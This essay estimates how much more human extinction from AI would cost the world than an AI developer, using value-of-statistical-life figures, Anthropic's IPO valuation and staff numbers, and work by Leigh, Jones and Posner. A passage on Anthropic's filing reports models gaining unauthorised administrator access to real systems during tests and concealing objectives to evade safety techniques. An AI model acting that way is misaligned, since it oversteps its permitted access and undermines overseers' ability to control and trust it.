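# How much more human extinction would cost the world than it would cost the AI developers who risk it

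## What is being compared, and how the ratio is defined

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was guided by more than 100 experts, describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think such a scenario could kill everyone. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Most of the measures that companies take to manage such risks are still voluntary.

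Suppose a company deploys a system that may kill everyone. If it does, the company's founders, staff and shareholders die, and their shares are worth nothing. About eight billion other people die too, and humanity loses whatever future it would have had. The company's share of that loss matters because people tend to judge a risk by what they themselves stand to lose. If their share is small, a gamble that is terrible for everyone else can look good to them.

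### Externalities and the loss ratio

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than those who decide on it. For example, a workshop owner can save $50 by tipping solvent into a stream. The solvent does $20 of damage to the owner's own well and $80 to the wells of neighbours downstream, and that $80 is the externality. The owner compares the $50 saving with the $20 of damage and tips the solvent in. Together, the owner and the neighbours lose $100 to save $50.

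Extinction involves an externality even though the developer would die along with everybody else and so has a reason to be careful. The workshop owner's own well is damaged too, and the owner still makes the wrong choice. The forum post *Stress externalities more in AI safety pitches* draws a parallel with carbon emissions. A polluting company's shareholders live under the same atmosphere as everyone else, but they bear so small a fraction of the damage that polluting can still be profitable. Bengio and colleagues argue that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so AI companies may have too little reason to spend money on preventing them.

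The private loss is what a developer, its owners or its decision-makers would themselves lose if humanity went extinct. The social loss is the total loss from extinction to everyone whose loss counts, including the private loss. The loss ratio is the social loss divided by the private loss, assuming in both cases that extinction happens. In the workshop example, the ratio is $100 ÷ $20 = 5.

The ratio depends on who counts as the developers and who counts as the world. The developers could be a chief executive, the shareholders or the whole workforce. Each has a different amount to lose, and the smaller the group, the larger the ratio. For the world, "everyone whose loss counts" could mean only people alive today or also include people not yet born.

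### Why the probability drops out

If *p* is the probability that the system kills everyone, *D* the private loss and *T* the social loss, then the developer's expected loss is *p* × *D* and the world's is *p* × *T*. The ratio of the world's expected loss to the developer's is *T* ÷ *D*, because *p* cancels. Two people can therefore agree on the loss ratio even if one puts the risk at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in a million. The same holds if humanity already faces some risk from elsewhere and the project adds to it, because the added risk multiplies both losses.

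Existing models have this structure, though with much smaller stakes. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that deploy AI and may suffer a cyber breach. A breach costs the firm *L* and outsiders a further *e* × *L*, so the ratio is 1 + *e*, whatever the chance of a breach. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is closer to the present question. It models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, in which a catastrophe ruins every player. The leading firm counts a loss of *D* and society loses 2*D*, so the ratio is 2. Even at that ratio, the leader deploys sooner than would be best for society. But the model's society has only two players, and a model that included eight billion bystanders would have a very different numerator.

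The probability cancels out of the ratio only if both sides face the same event. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction, in which the world loses 1,000 units and the developer loses 1, and a 10 per cent chance of a lesser disaster, in which the world loses 100 units and the developer loses nothing. The expected losses are then 20 and 0.01, a ratio of 2,000. If the chance of the lesser disaster is halved, the ratio falls to 1,500. Restricting the ratio to extinction avoids this problem but leaves out disasters that a developer might survive.

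A firm might neglect a common danger because it bears only a small share of the loss, but also because it has little effect on the probability. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy of very many firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, and the more they divert in total, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. Each investor allows for its own exposure to that loss but takes the probability as given, since one small firm barely changes it. An investor could therefore dread the loss and still see no reason to hold back. A leading AI developer is one of only a few, and its decisions may change the probability a good deal, so the loss ratio is the more relevant part of the problem for it.

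### What the ratio leaves out

A high loss ratio does not by itself mean that a project should stop. That decision also depends on the probability of disaster and the gains from success, which the ratio leaves out.

To take invented figures, if extinction would cost a developer $10 billion and the world $10 trillion, the loss ratio is 1,000. If the probability of extinction is 1 in 10,000, the developer's expected loss is $1 million and the world's is $1 billion. A project that would bring the world $5 billion in benefits is then worth the risk, but one that would bring $100 million is not, though a developer who expects to receive $50 million of it will want to go ahead. The loss ratio is 1,000 for both projects, and whether the developer's judgement differs from the world's depends on how that ratio compares with the ratio of gains. If a developer kept one thousandth of the benefits and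 bore one thousandth of the loss, its own interest would lead it to the same decision as the world's. Conflict arises when it keeps a larger share of the gains than it bears of the loss. The probability at which a decision-maker's expected gain equals its expected loss is its break-even risk, and the loss ratio is one reason a developer's break-even risk differs from everyone else's.

Economists have found cases on both sides. The Stanford economist Charles Jones once asked what risk of killing everyone would be acceptable if AI raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) recalls the surprising answer that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality. Pinter finds that private investment in AI capacity can be excessive in an economy with one sector, but gives a two-sector example in which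 the market invests too little. In that example, more AI capacity in one sector makes the other sector's product scarce, which raises its price and draws the AI agents in that sector back to useful work, so total diversion from useful work falls. The example is constructed and concerns lost output, so it has little bearing on extinction, but it shows that an externality does not by itself imply too much AI.

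### Leigh's lecture and the two parts of the social loss

A recent statement of the problem comes from Andrew Leigh, an economist and an assistant minister in the Australian government. He gave the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026, and the Australian Treasury published it as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh writes *M* for the effort that goes into reducing the risk of extinction, and argues that its marginal social benefit exceeds its marginal private benefit:

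MSB(*M*) > MPB(*M*)

If one more unit of effort cuts the probability of extinction by a small amount, whoever makes the effort gains that amount times *D*, and the world gains that amount times *T*. As long as the effort has no other effects, MSB ÷ MPB therefore equals *T* ÷ *D*, which is the loss ratio. Leigh gives the direction of the inequality but not its size.

Leigh attributes the gap to several forces, two of which directly affect the ratio. Survival is a global public good, so whoever pays for safety shares the benefit with everyone alive. People not yet born cannot vote, bargain or sue, although on some moral views they have the most at stake. Leigh also warns that official estimates of the risk may be too low. That would distort decisions even if a developer bore the entire loss, so it is a problem with *p*, not with the ratio.

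His other main idea is that extinction differs in kind from an ordinary disaster. He starts from a standard formula for social welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here u(c_t) is the wellbeing that people get from their consumption at time *t*, and ρ is the rate at which the formula discounts later wellbeing. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction, E is the expected value, and the sum runs from now into the indefinite future. Consumption falls in a recession or a war and later recovers, but extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, so every later term is 0.

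The formula combines two parts of the social loss that a comparison with developers has to separate. The present loss is the deaths of people now alive, and the future loss is the loss of future lives and their value. Jones's model also separates them, with one term for the remaining lifetime wellbeing of a person alive today and another for the welfare of future generations. He sets the second term to zero in his main calculation. Adding it is mathematically trivial, but deciding how large it should be is a philosophical problem, and on some moral views it is exactly zero.

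The split also shows why extinction needs separating from two outcomes that people often group with it, near-extinction and permanent disempowerment. Near-extinction kills most people but leaves survivors who might rebuild. If 99 per cent of people die, the present loss is nearly as large as in extinction. The future loss depends on the recovery chance, the probability that the survivors restore a civilisation with a long future. If that chance is 90 per cent, the expected future loss is roughly a tenth of what extinction would cause. A well-known comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit addresses how much weight that difference deserves. In permanent disempowerment, humans would lose control of their future to AI systems and never regain it, but they might go on living and having children, so the present loss need not include any deaths.

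Surveys and forecasts blur the distinction between extinction and other catastrophes. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That answer does not separate the chance of extinction from the chance of disempowerment. Leigh's lecture opens with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of extinction over the coming century, but later describes the same figure as the chance of an existential catastrophe, which also includes a collapse without recovery. This ambiguity does not affect the loss ratio, which does not depend on the probability, but it matters when anyone multiplies a loss by one of these percentages.

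### Counting in money or in lives

To put deaths and company shares on one scale, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If someone pays $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying, the VSL is $10,000 ÷ 0.001 = $10 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the idea with a group. If 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million in total and could expect one fewer death.

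Jones uses $10 million as the standard American figure, but other official values are higher. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, after adjustments for prices and incomes.

The EPA stresses that a VSL does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death, and its rules typically change people's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. Extinction risk may be far larger. Jones calculates that a VSL of $10 million implies each American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk, which is more than a year of average GDP per person. For a 10 per cent risk the figure would be $1 million, which most people do not have. In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that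 the method also treats the loss of all human life as the sum of the individual losses, which may not match what societies are willing to pay to avoid extinction.

Counting in lives avoids putting a price on life and treats everyone alike. Comparing one decision-maker's death with eight billion deaths gives a ratio of eight billion. But a count of lives leaves out wealth. At a VSL of $10 million, a fortune of $10 billion is worth as much as a thousand statistical lives, so an owner who loses both life and fortune would count as 1,001 lives in money terms and as one in a head count. Valuing lives in money is also biased, because richer people pay more to avoid the same risk. Chevalier notes that VSL estimates for Europe are about half the American ones. If a calculation uses a single VSL for everybody, that figure multiplies the deaths on both sides of the ratio, so it affects the result only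 through items with their own price, such as company shares. Future lives are harder to value in money, because nobody can ask unborn people what they would pay.

### The state of the estimates

Published work estimates parts of the loss ratio, but there is no agreed total. Jones gives a value per living person and calculates how much society should spend on safety, which averages over 8 per cent of GDP a year across his simulations, leaving out future generations. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate the share of consumption that a benevolent planner would give up to eliminate the risk, and find that it can be substantial even when the long-run risk looks almost negligible. Both results depend on the probability of the loss as well as its size, and Jones's also depends on how well safety spending works, so neither can be used as a measure of the social loss.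 Neither work estimates the denominator, which is what a real developer and its investors would lose.

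## What a developer and its investors lose if everyone dies

Extinction would destroy a company's worth to its owners, which is usually measured by market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Market value is a natural starting point for the private loss because it is easy to find. But it fits a bankruptcy better than an extinction, because the owners of a bankrupt company are still alive to feel the loss.

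### The value of the company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in an initial public offering (IPO). Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), trading opened at $111.50 a share, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, which valued it at about $1.75 trillion.

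OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is privately held, so its value depends on what a few large investors agree to pay. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) puts the valuation at $1.25 trillion in early November, below the $1.5 trillion OpenAI had originally hoped for. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, reported on 2 December that the round was still open at the lower valuation.

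Some listed companies are larger. When Anthropic's shares began trading, SpaceX, a rocket company that also competes with Anthropic in AI, was worth about $1.95 trillion and Microsoft $3.8 trillion. Much of that value comes from businesses other than AI, such as rockets and software, but extinction would end those too, so a Microsoft shareholder would lose the full value of their shares.

These totals are based on trades in a small part of each company. Anthropic's closing price and market value imply about 18 billion shares. The IPO and a private sale alongside it covered 1.44 billion of them, or 8 per cent, and the owners of the rest could not all have sold at that price. Estimates of the company's value also differ. Nine days before trading began, The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) gave a target of up to $1.02 trillion, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s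 IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives a valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the sale price. A lower expected price or a narrower count of shares could explain the gap.

Anthropic's market value is nearly seven times the roughly $259 billion that investors have put in. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion before the IPO and still had $131 billion of it. The IPO then brought the company about $91.6 billion and the private sale another $26.0 billion, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026).

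Market value is the better measure of what the owners lose, because it is what they give up by not selling. Someone who invested $1 billion in May 2026, when Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, held a stake worth roughly $1.7 billion by the end of the first day's trading. If the stake then became worthless, the investor would lose $1.7 billion. The capital figure matters more in an ordinary failure, because a company that went out of business with over $200 billion in the bank could return some of it to its owners. After an extinction, neither the money nor the shares would be of any use to them.

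In principle, a share price already reflects the chance of disaster. If investors thought there was a 10 per cent chance that everyone would die and the shares would be worth nothing, a company valuation of $1.75 trillion would imply a value of $1.75 trillion ÷ 0.9, or about $1.94 trillion, if humanity survives. The loss ratio compares extinction with survival, so the larger figure would be the correct loss. The correction is small next to the other uncertainties, and there is little sign that investors make this allowance.

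### Limited liability

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts. Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets does $10 billion of damage. Even if a court orders it to pay in full, the victims receive at most $2 billion. A shareholder with a $1 million stake loses $1 million, and would have lost the same if the damage had been $2 billion or $200 billion.

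The threat of damages therefore stops growing once the damages equal the value of the company. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, 175,000 deaths would use up Anthropic's market value of $1.75 trillion, and further deaths would legally cost its shareholders nothing more.

Extinction would leave no one to sue and no court to award damages, so the owners would lose only what they would lose anyway when the company ceased to exist. A law that made a developer pay in full for every death it caused could influence how it treats the risk of a disaster with survivors, but it would add nothing to the private loss from extinction.

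An insurer that expected to pay for a disaster would have reason to charge risky developers more, but no insurer expects to pay out after an extinction. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover.

Unpaid debts work the same way. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. If the company vanished, its suppliers would lose the income they had expected. This is part of the social loss but not the private loss, because shareholders do not owe the money.

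According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people whom its conduct materially affects. It must also pursue its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. These duties could change what the directors decide, but they do not change what the directors or shareholders would lose if everyone died. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the other people affected, can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

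### What Anthropic told its investors

US law requires a company selling shares to the public to describe what could hurt the investment. In the description it published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them, turn them into weapons or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. The word "existential" covers more than extinction. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335.

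Anthropic discussed loss of control in more detail, telling investors that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, could therefore introduce weaknesses into later models or lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls". Nolan adds that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic expects this may make alignment harder to measure.

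Some of the warnings describe things that have already happened. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

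Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in its risk factors. If that is right, SpaceX's prospectus for its June 2026 listing did not go as far, though Ortutay counted 38 pages of risk factors in it.

Mills finds Anthropic's filing unusually candid, but Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and plays down the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors.

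The purpose of a prospectus partly explains what Chakravorti complains about. The law requires a company to disclose risks to buyers of its shares, so Anthropic repeatedly presents harm to other people as a way for the company to lose money. In one passage that Ortutay quotes, about a serious accident with any leading AI system, including a competitor's, Anthropic lists damage to the industry's reputation, followed by public backlash and new regulation that could hurt its business. A harm that did not affect the company's revenue would have no obvious place in a prospectus.

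### An outside investor

A shareholder who does not work for the company would lose more than their stake if everyone died. An investor with $1 million in savings, including $50,000 in Anthropic shares, would lose $50,000 if Anthropic went bankrupt. If an Anthropic system killed everyone, the investor would lose the full $1 million, which is 20 times the stake, as well as their life.

If the investor sold the shares and put the $50,000 into government bonds, an extinction would still destroy $1 million and one life. The investor couldn't insure against this either, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Selling would also give up the chance of profit from the shares, and a small investor's sale would barely affect what the company does. A purely self-interested investor could therefore believe that the risk is high and still keep the shares.

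Comments from the financial industry fit this reasoning. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating agency S&P, answers "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence argues that the danger may even help AI companies, because businesses and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worries far more about operational failures. His example is CrowdStrike, a security firm that lost a good deal of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

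These remarks come from a few people, and Axios also quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky, who finds investors "all over the map". Some investors fear that talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute their shares. Investors can price that risk because they would still be alive to own a smaller share of the company.

The private loss could become enormous if it included the lives and savings of everyone who owns a few shares. At a VSL of $10 million each, the lives of a million shareholders would count for $10 trillion, nearly six times Anthropic's market value. Funds that track share indexes could spread ownership much further, although neither Anthropic nor SpaceX was yet in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, when Anthropic listed. As the group of owners grows, the private loss approaches the social loss and the loss ratio falls towards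 1. That lower ratio would be a poor guide to anyone's incentives, since most of these people have no influence over whether a system is safe to release. The loss ratio can explain a decision only if the private loss is that of the people who make the decision or those whose interests they serve.

### Executives and staff

Those who build and release a system would die with everyone else. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives the company's headcount at the end of September. At $10 million each, the value of their lives is

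5,300 × $10 million = $53 billion

At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life, the total is about $75 billion. Either total is small compared with the company's value. Anthropic's market value fell by about $260 billion between the opening and close of its first day on the stock market, nearly five times the value of its entire staff's lives at $10 million each.

The comparison changes if the VSL rises with income, as it usually does because each dollar matters less to richer people. Economists describe the relationship with an income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent:

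VSL = $10 million × (own income ÷ average income)^*e*

Here *e* is the elasticity. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. That is about $1.2 million a year for each of its 5,300 employees. This figure is rough, since the workforce may have grown during the year and personnel costs include more than take-home pay, but it makes it reasonable to assume an income of ten times the average.

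If *e* is 1, so that the VSL rises in proportion to income, each employee's life is valued at $100 million and the lives of all 5,300 staff at $530 billion. If *e* is 0.5, the values are about $32 million and $168 billion. Using these higher figures for staff and $10 million for everybody else would lower the loss ratio by a factor of three to ten, only because the staff are well paid.

Most of those employees do not decide whether to release a model. The seven co-founders will control 50.1 per cent of the shareholder votes through a special share that carries no financial rights, although they may also own ordinary shares. At $10 million each, their lives come to $70 million. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, and the company describes the trustees as financially disinterested. A trustee who owns no shares would lose one life and an ordinary person's savings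 in an extinction, even though the decision may involve a company worth $1.75 trillion.

### Counting the same loss twice

The earlier example counted an owner with a $10 billion fortune as 1,001 lives by adding the fortune to the value of the owner's life. This counts the fortune twice, because money is valuable to its owner for what it can buy, and the value placed on the owner's life already includes enjoying those purchases.

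In a simple model, a person has *T* years left, spends *c* a year and gets wellbeing u(c) from each year. If future years count as much as present ones, the VSL is

VSL = *T* × u(c) ÷ u′(c)

where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of spending in a year. Dividing by it turns wellbeing into dollars. Spending appears in the formula, and savings help to pay for spending.

Suppose someone with 40 years to live spends $50,000 a year and values each year of life at $250,000. Their value of a statistical life (VSL) is 40 × $250,000 = $10 million. Lifetime spending is $2 million, and the other $8 million is what life is worth to them beyond what they spend. If $500,000 of that spending would come from savings, adding the savings to the $10 million would count them twice, because the $10 million already includes the value of what they would buy.

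After an ordinary death, the heirs keep the savings. In an extinction the heirs die too, so the money becomes worthless. Adding it to the total would still count it twice, because each heir's VSL already covers what the heir would have spent, including the inheritance. An estimate of the private loss could reasonably include something for the pleasure the owner may have taken in the thought of leaving money behind, but not the full inheritance again.

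The standard VSL is probably too low for very rich people, although adding their wealth to it is a mistake. A founder with $10 billion could spend $250 million a year for 40 years, 5,000 times as much as the person in the example. If the VSL rises in proportion to spending, the founder's is $50 billion. With an elasticity of 0.5, it is about $700 million. If we instead measure the loss by the most the founder could pay to escape certain death, it is around $10 billion, because the founder can't pay more than the fortune and any future earnings. The value placed on this one death can therefore range from $10 million, the standard VSL, to $50 billion, depending on the method.

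Anthropic's market value of $1.75 trillion is likewise what its shareholders would lose if the company disappeared and they survived. In an extinction they would die too, and the value of their lives already includes what the shares would have bought them. Market value is still useful as a high estimate, because it is the amount that a board acting for its shareholders would see at risk. The value of staff lives, $53 billion, should not be added to it because many staff may own shares, though adding it would raise the total by only 3 per cent.

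### Low, middle and high estimates

The table below uses Anthropic because its headcount and market value are both known. Using OpenAI's valuation instead would lower the high estimate by a little under a third, and using Microsoft's would roughly double it. All three rows leave out legal damages, which would be zero, and anything decision-makers would pay to save other people. The first two rows count actual people, while the third converts market value into lives by dividing it by a VSL of $10 million. A VSL of $14.2 million would reduce the third row's total to about 123,000.

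| Estimate | Whose loss | Assumptions | In money | In lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One person who takes part in the decision | VSL of $10 million; wealth not added | $10 million | 1 |
| Middle | All of Anthropic's staff | 5,300 employees; VSL of $10 million each, whatever their pay; wealth not added | $53 billion | 5,300 |
| High | Anthropic's shareholders as a group | Market value at the close on 19 November 2026; lives and other investments not added | $1.75 trillion | 175,000 (converted at $10 million each) |

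## The money value of the deaths of everyone now alive

In money, the present loss is the number of people alive multiplied by a value for each life. The number of people is easy to find. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, and the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. At $10 million per life, the usual round figure for an American,

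8.3 billion × $10 million = $83 quadrillion

A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts world output of $126.3 trillion in 2026, so the total equals about 660 years of output. The total rises to $118 quadrillion at the $14.2 million per death that the US Department of Transportation now uses. The lower population figure would reduce either total by about 1 per cent.

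To avoid counting them twice, the sum leaves out homes, savings and companies. It includes the lives of the developer's own staff and shareholders.

### Adjusting for income

The $10 million figure reflects what Americans can afford. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) explains why economists lower it for poorer countries. American estimates imply that an average resident would pay nearly $1,000, or about 1.7 per cent of a year's income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. In some low-income countries $1,000 is most or all of a year's income, and people there have more urgent uses for it.

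The adjustment uses the formula that gave the income-based values for Anthropic's staff, with the world's average income in place of an employee's. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1 per cent of American output at more than $310 billion a year. Total output is therefore about $31 trillion, or $91,000 for each of 340 million people. World output in 2025 was $118.2 trillion, or about $14,400 for each of the 8.23 billion people then alive. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, the average life comes to

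$10 million × ($14,400 ÷ $91,000) ≈ $1.6 million

and 8.3 billion lives come to about $13 quadrillion.

An elasticity of 1, which makes the VSL proportional to income, is a middle choice. Robinson and colleagues report that recent reviews generally recommend about 0.8 for comparisons among rich countries and 1.0 to 1.2 for poorer ones. At the world's average income, an elasticity of 0.8 gives a total of roughly $19 quadrillion, and 1.2 gives $9 quadrillion.

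Price differences between countries matter about as much. A dollar buys more in poor countries than in rich ones, and the IMF's measure that adjusts for this puts world output in 2025 at $210 trillion. That raises the average value of a life to $2.8 million and the total to $23 quadrillion. Robinson and colleagues think this kind of measure better reflects what people have available to spend.

The starting value is also open to dispute. American agencies rely mainly on studies of the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, relies on surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety. For 2015, the American agencies valued a life at between $9 million and $10 million, and the OECD at about $4 million. Income differences explain only part of the gap. The OECD's value is 98 times annual income per head. Applied worldwide, that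 ratio gives a total of about $12 quadrillion.

Assigning a lower value to poorer people's lives is ethically problematic. With 2015 incomes and an elasticity of 1, a life in Burundi is valued at about $45,000 and one in Bermuda at $18.3 million, so one Bermudan counts as much as about 400 Burundians. The lower value has some justification when Burundi's government is deciding how much of its citizens' money to spend on safer roads. If it used the American figure, it would spend money on small reductions in risk when its citizens would rather spend it on food or schools. But an AI developer in California is exposing Burundians to a risk, not spending their money on their behalf, and their low incomes are no reason to count their deaths for less.

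Economics partly supports this objection, because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The average American has a little over six times the world's average income. If a dollar adds six times as much to the wellbeing of someone on the world's average income, then valuing that person's life at $1.6 million represents the same wellbeing as valuing an American's at $10 million. Converting from money to wellbeing thus cancels the income adjustment, and everyone counts equally. The $13 quadrillion total is therefore the better guide to what the world's people would pay for safety, while the $83 quadrillion total is the better guide to how much harm their deaths would do.

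### The loss ratio for present deaths

The table divides both totals by the private losses estimated earlier, and by a round $1 trillion, which is somewhat less than OpenAI's valuation.

| Private loss | Loss ratio at $10 million per life | Loss ratio with lives scaled to world income |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker's life, $10 million | 8.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| The lives of Anthropic's staff, $53 billion | 1.6 million | 245,000 |
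| A company worth $1 trillion | 83,000 | 13,000 |
| Anthropic's market value, $1.75 trillion | 47,000 | 7,400 |

The middle column also gives the ratio in lives. Dividing 8.3 billion deaths by 5,300 deaths gives 1.6 million. Dividing 8.3 billion by 175,000, which is Anthropic's market value divided by $10 million per life, gives 47,000.

The right-hand column scales the value of the world's lives to income but leaves the developers' staff at $10 million each, although they earn far more than the average American. Valuing the staff by the same rule, at $530 billion in total, would cut the second row from 245,000 to about 25,000. Even without that correction, the column counts an employee as worth more than six average people, purely because the employee is American.

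Scaling by income changes the loss ratio by a factor of about six. Measuring the developer's loss as the value of the whole company rather than one decision-maker's life changes it by a factor of more than 100,000. Any single loss ratio therefore depends mostly on whose interests are assumed to guide the developer.

### Why the total exceeds the world's wealth

Nobody could pay $83 quadrillion to prevent extinction. Even on the generous assumption that all the world's wealth is worth ten years of output, it would come to only $1.3 quadrillion. The value of the deaths can exceed the world's wealth because a VSL is a rate for small changes in risk. Similarly, a commuter who pays $1 to save a minute would not pay $525,600 to save a year at the same rate.

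The $83 quadrillion total makes sense when multiplied by a small probability. For a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction, the result is $83 billion, or $10 from each person. For a 1-in-10,000 risk, it is $1,000 each, which many people could not pay. The income-scaled figure for the same risk is $160 each, or $1.3 trillion in total, about 1 per cent of the world's annual output. At a risk of 1 in 100, even the income-scaled figure is $16,000 each, more than the average person's share of annual output.

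The method therefore stops working somewhere between the last two examples. Parson (2007) notes in *The Big One* that in the standard models the value of a life is constant only below some level of risk, typically about 1 in 1,000. Above that level, people begin to run out of money, and each further dollar is harder to give up.

This suggests reading the loss ratio more carefully, as a comparison of the value of a small reduction in risk. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in a million. The shareholders of a $1 trillion company would gain $1 million in expected value, and the world's people would together be willing to pay $83 billion for the measure, or $13 billion if their payments are scaled to income. The ratios are again 83,000 and 13,000, but this calculation doesn't require anyone to put a price on certain extinction.

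For a large risk, one could instead use the most that people could pay to avoid it. If the world's wealth is $1.3 quadrillion, the ratio of the world's loss to that of a $1 trillion company falls to about 1,300. But this measures what people own rather than what they would lose, so the death of someone with no money would count for nothing. One could also ask how much money people would demand to accept certain death. Most would refuse any amount because they could not spend it, so their answers could not be added into a usable total.

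Adding up individual VSLs may also understate the cost of extinction. Robinson and colleagues point out that what people pay for their own safety reflects a choice between spending money while alive and leaving it to others. If everyone dies, there is nobody to leave it to, so people have less reason to hold money back and might pay more for safety. People would also pay something to keep their children and friends alive, which a VSL based only on their own risk leaves out.

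Other dangers also affect the answer. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, when society removes one possible disaster, it becomes somewhat less willing to pay to prevent the next. An asteroid defence, for example, can lose some of its value when climate change becomes less threatening, even though the risk from asteroids hasn't changed. This affects how much to spend more than it affects the loss ratio, because the other dangers threaten developers too.

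In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Leigh accepts that the standard tools of economics suit small changes and risks with a known price. But he thinks that without cost–benefit analysis we would lose a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of extinction. That seems right for small changes in risk, where the sums correspond to payments people could make.

### Posner's $600 trillion

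Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, made an early attempt at pricing extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He arrived at $600 trillion, less than 1 per cent of the $83 quadrillion above. Parson, reviewing the book, sets out how Posner built it:

6 billion deaths × 2 × $50,000 = $600 trillion

Posner doubled the number of deaths to account for people who would never be born, so the loss of everyone then alive is half of his total, or $300 trillion. This is lower than $83 quadrillion mostly because he valued each life at $50,000. He accepted the usual estimates of a few million dollars per life in rich countries, but divided the value by about a hundred for any risk below 1 in a million.

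Parson finds none of Posner's three reasons for cutting the value of a life persuasive. Posner argued that studies of people's choices do not cover such tiny risks. Parson replies that they hardly could, since even at $5 million a life the sums involved would be a few dollars or less, and that a lack of evidence does not support a lower value. Posner also argued that people ignore tiny risks, but people often overestimate risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded. Posner's third reason was that the value of a life changes at high risks, so it might also change at very low ones. Parson answers that the models that predict the change at high risks also imply a constant value at low ones. Using a more conventional value would multiply the $600 trillion by 40 to 100, giving $24 quadrillion to $60 quadrillion.

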